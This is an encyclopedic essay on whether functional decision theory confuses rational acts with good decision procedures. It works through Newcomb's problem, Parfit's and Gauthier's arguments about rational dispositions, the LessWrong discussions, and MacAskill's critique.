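# The charge that functional decision theory confuses right acts with good decision procedures

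## What do causal and functional decision theory evaluate?

Decision theory studies what it is rational for an agent to do under uncertainty, given her beliefs and how much she values the possible results. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative to the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT), which most specialists favour, and evidential decision theory (EDT). Their main argument was that, across a range of decision problems, agents who follow FDT get more of what they want than agents who follow either rival.

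Critics often reply that it may be better to be the kind of agent who follows FDT, but that this doesn't make the agent's acts rational, because a good habit of mind can still lead to a mistaken act. William MacAskill made this reply in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using terms from moral philosophy, where people had long debated the same distinction. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what each theory ranks, and the theories differ most visibly over a puzzle about two boxes.

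### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds \$1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who has been right in 99% of such cases predicted her choice. The predictor put \$1,000,000 in box B if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the prediction was that she would take both. Nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain.

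| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

In either column, the agent gets \$1,000 more by taking both boxes. But people who take both nearly always find box B empty, while people who take only box B nearly always get \$1,000,000.

Gary Drescher's 2006 variant makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B only if it predicts that the agent would leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should leave the \$1,000 even when she can see that both boxes are full, though they acknowledge that most people who have considered the case disagree. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice because it guarantees her \$1,000 more. He accepts that most two-boxers leave with \$1,000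 and almost all one-boxers leave with a million.

### Expected utility, and the causal way of calculating it

Followers of all three theories try to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average: take each possible outcome, multiply its value to the agent by the probability that it would come about if she acted that way, and add up the results. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares,

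$$EU(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

Here $a$ is an act, $o_1$ to $o_N$ are the possible outcomes, $U(o_j)$ is the utility of outcome $o_j$, and $x$ is what the agent has observed. $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)$ is the probability of $o_j$ in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does $a$ after observing $x$. Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility in dollars, so a second thousand dollars is worth as much as the first.

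Causal and functional decision theory disagree about how to interpret the hooked arrow. To find the value of an act she has not yet performed, the agent has to imagine performing it and decide which other facts would change along with it.

Evidential decision theorists read the arrow as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome is given that she does $a$, so every correlation between her act and the rest of the world counts, whatever its cause. The best act is the one she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so a follower of EDT will normally take only that box. If both boxes are transparent and she can see the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there, so she takes both.

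Causal decision theorists count only what the act brings about. Schwarz puts the contrast another way in his textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*: an agent sorts the possibilities into states of the world that must be independent of her act, and EDT requires that independence to be probabilistic where CDT requires it to be causal. Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal rule as

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

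$P$ is the agent's probability distribution over how things might be, and $G$ is a graph whose arrows show which variables causally influence which. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acts open to her. $V$ is the utility of the outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its expected value. $\mathrm{OBS}=x$ means that she takes her observation $x$ as given. "Argmax" picks the act that makes the expression after it largest. The notation $\mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a)$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the variable for the agent's physical act to $a$, recomputing everything causally downstream of it, and leaving all other variables alone.

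In the opaque problem the contents of box B are not downstream of the act. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that box B is full. Intervening on her act leaves $p$ unchanged, so the comparison is

$$\text{one box: } \ p \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } \ p \times 1{,}001{,}000 + (1-p)\times 1{,}000 \;=\; p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is better by \$1,000 whatever $p$ is. An agent who reasons this way and knows that the predictor can follow her reasoning will expect box B to be empty, but will still take both boxes. If the boxes are transparent, she sees that $p$ is 1, and two-boxing is still better by \$1,000.

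### The functional way of calculating it

Unlike causal decision theory, FDT holds that an agent who makes a choice settles the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and yields an act. A reliable predictor has some representation of that rule, perhaps a mental model, notes or a computer simulation. If the rule yields "one box" on her inputs, an accurate representation of it does too, even if the predictor consulted it last year.

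Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the connection with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither sends the other a signal, but anyone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both displays depend on the answer to the same sum. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two events when both depend on the output of the same function, even if neither causes the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer and would have written something else had the answer been different. Coincidences don't count. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the color of the other.

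The formula for FDT puts subjunctive dependence in the place where CDT has causal dependence:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

Most of the symbols carry over, though $G$ must now represent logical and mathematical dependencies as well as causal ones. The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of her decision function on the inputs $P$, $G$ and $x$. She can reason about this variable before she knows its value, just as she can reason about a sum before working it out. She intervenes on this variable instead of on her physical act.

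In the opaque problem, setting the output to "one box" changes the act and also the likely prediction, so box B is full with probability 0.99. Setting it to "both boxes" brings that probability down to 0.01. The expected utilities are

$$\text{one box: } \ 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } \ 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

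so a follower of FDT takes one box.

Once she has finished her calculation, the agent is 99% sure that box B is full, which seems to give her a reason to take the other box too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this further reasoning is also part of the function's computation. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to imagine the function outputting "both boxes", and in that scenario box B is probably empty. This does not require any influence to travel back in time. On their view, holding the prediction fixed while varying the act is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum whose answer is still 7336.

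A causal decision theorist will find this unpersuasive, since the contents of the box are already fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own sense in which one act is better than another. The causal theorist's "\$1,000 better either way" therefore only restates the causal method, and the functional comparison has no more independent authority. They prefer for this reason to judge theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve, which is why so much of the later dispute is about what that measure can establish.

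EDT gives the same two totals as FDT in the opaque problem. The two theories differ when a correlation doesn't come from a shared computation. In Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of simple EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on their decision, either causally or subjunctively. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the example badly confused once one fills in its details, and keep it for its historical importance. It still shows that FDT preserves more correlations than CDT and fewer than EDT.

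Another difference between the two formulas matters when the boxes are transparent. In CDT the observation $x$ appears as a known fact, so an agent who sees a full box compares only scenarios in which the box is full. In FDT the observation is an input to the function, so an agent who sees a full box is settling the function's output for the input "full". When she imagines that output being "both boxes", she imagines a world in which the predictor foresaw it and she most likely never saw a full box. The comparison is almost the same as with an opaque box, and she leaves the \$1,000.

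Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is closely related to FDT. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make, by its expected utility before she observes anything. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger (2021) describes FDT as an umbrella term for UDT-style approaches, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that their own preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies.

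FDT also has technical problems that CDT lacks. A function has only one possible output for a given input, so an agent who considers it yielding a different one is reasoning about a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to work out the required graph from observation. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. He argues that whether it computes something different or the same thing in another notation depends on how one reads the symbols, and that the same would be true of a predictor's simulation. If he is right, FDT often does not determine what an agent should do. The charge about acts and procedures applies even if subjunctive dependence is perfectly clear and every functional agent knows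 what to do.

### Acts, rules and procedures

MacAskill calls the kind of thing that a theory assesses its *evaluative focal point*. In both ethics and decision theory this is usually acts, but it can also be characters, motives, dispositions, beliefs, or sets of rules. Philosophers generally present CDT as a theory that assesses acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as a way of ranking the options in a given decision problem, and Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* defines both CDT and EDT as accounts of what makes an option choiceworthy. FDT, read strictly, ranks outputs of a function. The same output may occur both when the agent reaches for a box and in a simulation that someone ran long before.

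A theory can also judge acts by first evaluating something else. MacAskill's example is Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which assesses sets of rules by their consequences and then counts an act as right if it conforms to the best set. MacAskill calls such a theory *direct* about rules and *indirect* about acts. On Hooker's view, the right act may have worse consequences than another act available to the agent. CDT is direct about acts because it ranks each act by its own expected effects. A theory of rational action would be indirect if it ranked ways of deciding by how well agents do with them, and then called an act rational because the best way of deciding leads to it. MacAskill found it unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares intend FDT as a theory of this kind.

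His other distinction is between a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or rational, whether or not anyone deliberates by it. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to make choices. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player who chose her moves by consulting only that criterion would play badly. Sensible players rely on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early and valuing a rook above a bishop, which are good because they tend to produce wins. Similarly, a person can satisfy a criterion of rightness without having heard of it, or fall short of it because she tries too hard to apply it. The second possibility is a familiar worry about utilitarianism. Toby Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, reports many consequentialists' answer, which is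 that their theory recommends deciding in whatever way leads to the best outcome and does not require constantly calculating consequences.

The formulas for CDT and FDT do not settle whether they state a standard for right acts or a procedure for making decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can read the causal formula as a constraint on how the agent should assign probabilities to hypothetical outcomes, or as a step-by-step method. They treat the evidential formula the same way, adding that a person could follow it scrupulously or a programmer could build it into a machine. Their opening account of FDT offers a normative principle for action but also describes the rational agent as someone who follows a certain decision procedure.

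Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance with some sympathy for CDT, proposed labels that distinguish the two uses. R_CDT is the criterion that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value of any available decision. P_CDT is the procedure of always making the decisions that are rational under R_CDT. One can accept R_CDT and still not want to run P_CDT. Suppose that before the predictor makes any forecast, someone offers the agent a treatment that will make her reliably one-box. Accepting it will very probably cause the predictor to fill box B, so accepting is rational under R_CDT, even though the treatment will later make her give up \$1,000 without causing any gain.

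P_FDT is the procedure of always doing what FDT recommends. Garfinkel's R_UDT is a rival criterion, on which an act is rational only if the best procedure would have chosen it. The best procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it consistently over her lifetime. R_UDT is an indirect criterion for acts, and anyone who accepts it will see no difference between having the best procedure and acting rationally. Those who reject it can distinguish the two. The charge against FDT is that the success of agents who run P_FDT shows at most that P_FDT is a good procedure to have, while R_CDT may still be the correct account of which acts are rational.

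## How did philosophers come to separate the right act from the best disposition?

Utilitarians drew this distinction to defend their own theory, long before anyone proposed FDT. According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if nothing else the agent could do would produce more well-being overall. Critics objected that applying this test to real situations leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. R. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that the critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. If so, a person who cannot calculate the consequences of her options has a reason not to decide by calculating, but that inability is no evidence about which option is right.

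Robert Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, noted that one can also apply the test of utility directly to motives, as Jeremy Bentham did, instead of assuming that the best motive is an all-controlling desire to maximise utility. Peter Railton developed the idea in a 1984 article on alienation. A husband who visits his wife only after working out that the visit would do the most good may be a worse husband for it, and may do less good over his life. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" judges acts by their consequences but decides in whatever way works best, and keeps attachments that sometimes lead him to do less good than he could. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls the view that separates a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness "Hare- or Railton-style", after R. M. Hare and Railton.

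### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made a similar argument about rationality. He examined the Self-interest Theory. On this theory, each person's one ultimate rational aim is that her own life go as well as possible, and she acts rationally if she does what she can expect to benefit her most. CDT doesn't limit what people may want in this way, but on both theories, whether an act is rational depends on what it will bring about.

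Parfit argued that a person often doesn't benefit from being someone who never does what she believes will be worse for her. In his example, a writer named Kate cares so much about the quality of her books that she finds her work rewarding, but she sometimes works until she collapses with exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would reliably do so only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her.

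In another case, which decision theorists now call Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver's car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other motorist will take her home if he believes her promise to pay him afterwards. She cannot lie convincingly, and she knows paying will only cost her money once she is home. Since she never does what is worse for her, she knows she won't pay. She therefore cannot sincerely promise to pay, and she spends the night in the desert.

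Parfit denied that such cases refute the Self-interest Theory. The driver suffers because of her disposition, which the theory does not recommend. Her ultimate aim is that her life go well, and being rational is not a further aim, so she should become trustworthy if she can. Parfit compared her to a patient who ignores a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and then dies, which is not the doctor's fault.

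This defence has the odd consequence that people who accept the theory should sometimes make themselves disposed to do things that are irrational by the same theory. Parfit thought that any plausible theory would have this consequence, and he argued for it with a case he called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber gives a man five minutes to open his safe, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. Refusing is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold inside, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. He reels about the room, begging the robber to kill the children he loves, and no threat or torture can now make him open the safe.

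It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house. But his behaviour under the drug is still crazy. Parfit therefore rejected the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to lose it. He called the man's condition "rational irrationality". Kate can similarly say that her overwork is irrational but that she is not, because it would be irrational to give up the desire that leads to it.

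Parfit calls the moral counterpart "blameless wrongdoing". In his example, Clare, a consequentialist, gives her child some benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She believes that this is wrong, but also that it would be wrong to rid herself of her love for her child, since people who lack such love make the world worse on the whole. She concludes that she acted wrongly but deserves no blame.

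Many people will doubt that Clare did anything wrong, so Parfit added a case that doesn't depend on consequentialism. A criminal will kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that if he agrees, the criminal will later use the film to threaten his career, and that to protect it he himself will help with minor crimes. He ought to agree, to save his children. But he still acts wrongly when he later helps with the crimes merely to save his career.

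A theory may even imply that people should stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory *self-effacing* and holds that it may still be the best one. But philosophers disagree about whether self-effacement counts against a theory such as CDT.

### Gauthier's thesis

David Gauthier thought that Parfit had separated acts from dispositions too sharply. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that most people cannot reliably hide their intentions, so if they intend to break agreements whenever they would gain by it, others won't make agreements with them. They would do better to be trustworthy. On his view, a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do best by having it, and an act is rational if it expresses such a disposition. In MacAskill's terms, the theory is direct about dispositions and indirect about acts. Keeping a promise can therefore be rational even when the agent knows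 that breaking it would benefit her.

In a later essay, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) pointed out that he and Gauthier both think people should become trustworthy if they can. But Gauthier infers that if a disposition is the best one to have, acting on it is rational, and Parfit rejects that inference. Critics of FDT reject the same inference about decision procedures.

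### The threat-ignorer

Parfit tested the inference by applying Gauthier's argument about promises to threats. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One becomes a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats, however bad the result for himself. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. She can free herself by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, who always ignores threats, and letting him see that she has changed. He will then have no reason to threaten her, since she would ignore the threat and he would carry it out, killing them both.

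She makes the change and gains her freedom. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, he threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut she has just picked. She knows he will do it. She ignores the threat, and they both die.

Her refusal is rational on Gauthier's account, because she had excellent reason to acquire the disposition that led to it. Parfit thinks it is irrational to die for a coconut, even if it was sensible to become someone who would. Gauthier accepted his account's conclusion in *Morals by Agreement*, writing "We are unmoved". He later revised his view, and held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so she can rationally give up the coconut.

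Parfit then altered the story so that, without her disposition, the threat-ignorer would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Acquiring the disposition made her life go better, so Gauthier's revised principle again implies that she should refuse and die. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so she will soon be free if she gives in now. It would plainly be rational for her to lose the disposition if she could. Parfit saw no reason why acting on a disposition should still be rational when keeping it is irrational.

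Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. The threat-ignorer could then rationally save herself, but Gauthier would lose his defence of keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits a person while others are deciding whether to make an agreement with her. Once they have done their part, if she could secretly break her word, she would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

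A variant of the armed robbery is a problem even for this weaker principle. Suppose the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't have to behave strangely to convince him. The man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good to anyone, but they result from a disposition that is protecting his family at that moment. On Gauthier's view they are therefore rational, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

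Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence. If it is rational to intend to retaliate, he held, then it is also rational to do so if deterrence fails. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that the retaliation would be. Gauthier answered that people who accept a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that such policies require only the intention or the disposition, and that the harmful acts are unwelcome side-effects.

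Gauthier also claimed that people who accept his theory do better than people who accept the Self-interest Theory. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful even if it is false. Gauthier had conceded this when he imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Gauthier's theory would gain no support even if the Self-interest Theory recommended believing it. The two theories are incompatible, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its recommendations are not evidence for anything. Parfit credits this objection to Shelly Kagan.

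### Gauthier's revision

In *Assure and Threaten*, which Parfit's essay does not take into account, Gauthier (1994) shifted his focus from dispositions to deliberative procedures. He held that a procedure is rational if using it does most to make the agent's life go well, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects, and that an act is rational if such a procedure supports it.

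Gauthier considers two neighbouring farmers whose crops ripen about a week apart. Each would do better with the other's help, but the farmer who harvests first is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by helping in return. Her neighbour will help only if she sincerely assures him that she will help him afterwards. She cannot sincerely assure him of this if she believes she will have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes. Gauthier concludes that she should consider it rational to return the help, because doing so is part of the best course of action she could have chosen.

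Gauthier reached the same verdict on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. An experimenter who is good at reading intentions will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She gets the money before the time comes to drink, and keeps it whether or not she drinks. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational, but Gauthier thought it was, because she could not have formed the intention without being willing to drink.

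On Gauthier's new account, an agent should honour a commitment only if she expects that doing so will leave her better off than if she had never made it. The retiring farmer passes this test because she ends up better off than if she had harvested alone, and the toxin drinker passes because she gains a million dollars for a day's illness. Failed threats normally don't pass, because carrying one out leaves the person who made it worse off than if she had kept quiet. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence. He still allowed for policies of threatening, since a firm that retaliates against price-cutting may lose on one occasion and be ahead overall. But he held that no gain from a policy could make it rational to carry out a threat that brings disaster on oneself.

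By this standard Parfit's islander should give up the coconut, unless her disposition has already brought her benefits that outweigh her death. But the standard has a cost, which Gauthier illustrated with another pair of farmers. One of them gets 5 units of value if she harvests alone. If her neighbour helps her and she helps him in return, she gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. An unconditional promise to return his help would therefore be worth

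$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 0 = 6.4$$

to her, which is better than 5. If she turns out to be unlucky, though, keeping the promise would leave her with 0, less than she would have had without promising, so Gauthier's test permits her to break it. Her neighbour can foresee this. He gets 10 if she returns his help, nothing if she doesn't, and 9 if he works alone. A promise that she will keep only when she is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he refuses.

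Gauthier had previously held that she should keep the promise even when she is unlucky, because it was rational to make it and nothing has happened that she did not allow for. He gave this up because it requires an agent to stick to a plan after learning that it has turned out badly. Because UDT evaluates policies in advance, it favours keeping the promise in both cases if the neighbour can predict what she will do. Defenders of UDT thus hold a position close to the one Gauthier abandoned. Christopher Meacham and Preston Greene have since defended theories in the same tradition.

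### The dispute reaches LessWrong

Yudkowsky, Dai and others developed UDT and timeless decision theory (TDT), another forerunner of FDT, largely on the online forum LessWrong. Richard Chappell put Parfit's arguments to them there in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010). Yudkowsky had advised people to look at which agents leave with the most money and infer from that what is reasonable. Chappell treated this as Gauthier's method. He imagined a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who exceeds a minimal level of rationality. People would then be better off being irrational, but that would not make irrational acts reasonable.

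Chappell also retold the story of the threat-ignorer. Tom straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe does so, then takes a pill that visibly disposes him to ignore all threats. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat and both die. Chappell drew the same lesson for Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky had said that a two-boxer envies only a one-boxer's choice. Chappell replied that the two-boxer really wants to have a one-boxer's disposition, so that the predictor fills the box, and then to take both boxes through some unpredictable fluke.

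One commenter objected that TDT and UDT are meant for situations in which the world responds only to what an agent would do, not to why she would do it. Chappell's demon punishes a way of thinking, whatever it leads to. The objection is a good answer to the demon case but not to Joe's, because Tom normally decides whether to threaten Joe by considering how Joe would react. The commenter also noted that the predictor in Newcomb's problem isn't wrong. If it also foresees flukes, the two-boxer in Chappell's example cannot get what she wants.

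Another commenter, who defended standard game theory, argued that people in these examples don't want to be irrational. They want others to believe they will play a particular strategy, and once others believe it and respond, playing that strategy is their best response. This explains why Joe's disposition usually protects him, but it doesn't justify his last act, since ignoring Tom is not the best response to a threat Tom has already made and will carry out.

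*Why one-box?*, an anonymous post on the same forum, defended two-boxers in an imaginary dialogue. They can agree that one-boxers end up richer, and that it is rational to adopt a theory that recommends one-boxing whenever the prediction has not yet been made. But they credit a decision only with the winnings it causes, and in Newcomb's problem two-boxing causes a gain of \$1,000.

Some readers replied that two-boxers treat decisions as if they "fall out of the sky uncaused". To evaluate taking both boxes, a two-boxer imagines a different act while holding the prediction fixed, even though the same facts about her produced the act and the prediction. The poster answered that two-boxers can accept that decisions have causes and still use interventions to work out what decisions bring about. Another reader asked whether one-boxers make the same assumption about decision algorithms. A one-boxer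 who follows FDT does something similar, since she imagines a different output while ignoring whatever gave her her algorithm.

In a further reply, a commenter compared Newcomb's problem to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would rather both cooperate than both defect. If a player's opponent is their own reflection in a mirror, they would be foolish to defect on the grounds that defecting is better whatever the reflection does. A two-boxer will say that the player's move causes the reflection's move, whereas choosing boxes doesn't cause the prediction. The commenter thought this begged the question by assuming that only causal connections matter. The poster had already given the two-boxer's answer, that people make decisions to bring about good results, not to infer them. Neither side had an argument that the other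 had to accept.

### Do Parfit's cases apply to functional decision theory?

FDT does not depend on the inference that Parfit attacks. Someone who follows it asks which output of her decision function, on the inputs she now has, would be best given everything that depends on that output, rather than asking which disposition she should acquire and then acting on the answer. She would take one box even if the predictor had acted before she had any chance to change her dispositions. A defender of FDT can agree that, as Parfit's examples show, it can be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to act on it.

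A defender of FDT can also agree with Parfit about the man who burns his manuscripts. The robber gives up because he saw the man take the drug, and his decision doesn't depend on whether the man's decision function outputs "burn the manuscripts". Burning them therefore only does harm, according to both FDT and CDT. In the hitchhiker's case, by contrast, the motorist's decision to stop depends on a prediction of whether she will pay, so FDT counts the rescue in favour of paying. Parfit would reply to Gauthier that the rescue required only the disposition to pay, and that the payment is a side-effect. A defender of FDT would answer that a reliable prediction depends on what the hitchhiker's decision function outputs when it is time to pay, so she cannot hold the rescue fixed and imagine not paying.

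The threat-ignorer is harder for FDT. Suppose that she cannot tell whether a threat is deliberate or a slip, so that her function receives the same input either way. Let $C$ be what she loses by a life of servitude, $D$ what she loses by dying, and $q$ the probability that the bomber will threaten her by mistake even though she ignores threats. If her function's output is "give in", he will exploit her, and she loses $C$. If it is "ignore", her expected loss is $qD$. FDT then favours ignoring the threat whenever

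$$qD < C$$

If death is ten times as bad for her as servitude, she should ignore threats as long as the chance of a slip is below 10%. This is still true after he has made the threat and she knows that refusing will kill her.

He refrains from deliberate threats only because she ignores them. She might therefore reason that this threat must be a slip and that she can safely give in this once. But if she gave in whenever she reasoned this way, he could foresee it and would have reason to threaten her on purpose.

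FDT gives her more flexibility than Gauthier's permanent dispositions did, because a function can have different outputs for different inputs. If she could see directly that he had forgotten who he was dealing with, and he couldn't fake it, she could give up the coconut on those occasions without inviting other threats. She could also give in when a rescue party is on the beach, as long as his willingness to threaten her doesn't depend on what she would do then.

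Where she has no such evidence, FDT implies that she should knowingly let herself be killed over a coconut, a conclusion Gauthier accepted in 1986 and later took back. Her refusal doesn't rest on mistakenly inferring that an act is rational because it comes from a good disposition, so Parfit's principles about acquiring motives don't explain what is wrong with it. His example has to work as a direct counterexample to FDT, and its force depends on how confident one is that refusing would be irrational.

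## What exactly does the charge say?

MacAskill makes the charge in one section of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a long note he posted online. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the amount of utility achieved as the most important test of a decision theory. MacAskill agrees with the spirit of this test, but argues that they apply it in several senses, none of which gives FDT much support.

### Six senses of "more utility"

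MacAskill quotes thirteen passages from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and sorts them into six groups. The largest group, with five passages, is about agents who follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these agents "get more of what they want out of life". In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, for example, the motorist rescues followers of FDT and leaves followers of CDT in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares twice judge agents by their average payoff over repeated play. In one passage, an agent faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion problem, and they expect her to do best on average if she takes one box and smokes. Of causal, evidential and functional decision theory, only functional decision theory (FDT) recommends both choices.

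Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents get more utility "in expectation" in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill objects that they don't say when the agent should form this expectation, and that the timing changes which choice does better. Before a 99% accurate predictor has acted, someone who would leave the \$1,000 behind only if box B is full can expect \$990,010, and someone who would always take both boxes can expect \$11,000. Once the agent sees that both boxes are full, she gets \$1,000,000 by taking only box B and \$1,001,000 by taking both.

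They also appeal to the amount of utility that decision theories tend to achieve in practice. One of their everyday examples is a person who wants to get fit but hates exercise. If she follows CDT, she skips the gym every time, because going today won't make her go next week. If she follows FDT, she goes, because she regards today's decision and next week's as outputs of the same function.

Elsewhere they limit the claim to "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on which theory she holds. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. A problem in which a mind reader gave a million dollars only to followers of EDT would be unfair. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness exactly, and MacAskill thinks that success in an undefined class of problems is weak evidence.

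The last sense counts what happens in worlds other than the agent's own. Suppose a blackmailer has a program that will publish secrets about herself and her victim, costing each of them \$1,000,000, unless the victim sends her \$1,000 within a day. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. People who would pay always lose \$1,000. People who would refuse lose

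$$0.0009 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900$$

dollars on average. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even after the letter arrives and she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She then loses a million dollars in the world she actually lives in, because refusing does better across all the worlds she considers. MacAskill doesn't find this a compelling way to compare theories. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by it, depending on which worlds one may pick.

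Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, told MacAskill that he had another measure in mind, expected utility calculated with the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this measure.

### From successful agents to rational acts

MacAskill takes the claim about agents to be the main one, and restates it as the claim that running FDT would produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime. The word "lifetime" is his, and Yudkowsky and Soares usually make narrower claims about particular problems. But those claims also credit a way of deciding with results that the act itself doesn't cause. For example, the motorist rescues the hitchhiker before she pays, because of how she would later decide.

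Results of this kind rank decision procedures. Concluding that paying is the rational act requires a further premise, such as that an act is rational if the best procedure selects it. This premise plays the same role as Hooker's appeal to the best set of rules, so MacAskill concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares are giving an indirect account of rational acts.

He thinks this causes trouble whichever way one reads FDT. If FDT is a decision procedure, it is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which their supporters propose as criteria for rational acts, so it is odd to treat it as their rival. A causal decision theorist could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the success of FDT's followers without changing her view of which acts are rational.

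As a procedure, FDT would also have to be judged against procedures that need much less computation. MacAskill says he is very glad that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, because his brain couldn't do their calculations at every moment. Even when he works out an expected value explicitly, he doesn't consider every possible act and every state of the world, which would take years. He almost always relies on rough rules of thumb. The best procedure for a real agent would be a collection of such rules, which would depend on her circumstances.

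Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody could solve their equations for a realistic model of the world. They study ideal agents because they expect the relative strengths and weaknesses of the three theories to carry over to limited agents who approximate them. This is plausible, but they don't test it. It is also unclear whether good rules of thumb would count as approximations of FDT in particular. For example, FDT supports the rule "Keep your promises" when others can predict what one will do, but a causal decision theorist can also recommend it, since a reputation for honesty has good effects.

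Demski suggested avoiding the problem by asking which output would be best in a single situation, instead of which procedure an agent should run all her life. Limits on what the agent can calculate then matter much less. But this would make FDT a standard for single decisions, and its defenders would need to show that it is a better standard than CDT.

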